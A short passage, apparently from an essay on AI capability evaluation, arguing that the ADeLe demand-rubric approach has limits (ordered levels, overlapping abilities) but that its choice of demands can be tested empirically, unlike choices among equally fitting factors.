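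ADeLe depends on whether the experts chose the right demands, rather than on which factor is real. Its levels are ordered categories, so Lewis's objection to intervals applies to them too. Its 18 abilities overlap, and 11 broader ones predict about as well, which suggests that the exact list is partly a matter of convenience. But the choice of demands can be tested, unlike the choice among factors that fit equally well. If the rubrics omit a demand that makes a task hard, predictions for that task will be wrong, and an evaluator can discover the omission by running harmless tasks with the same demand.
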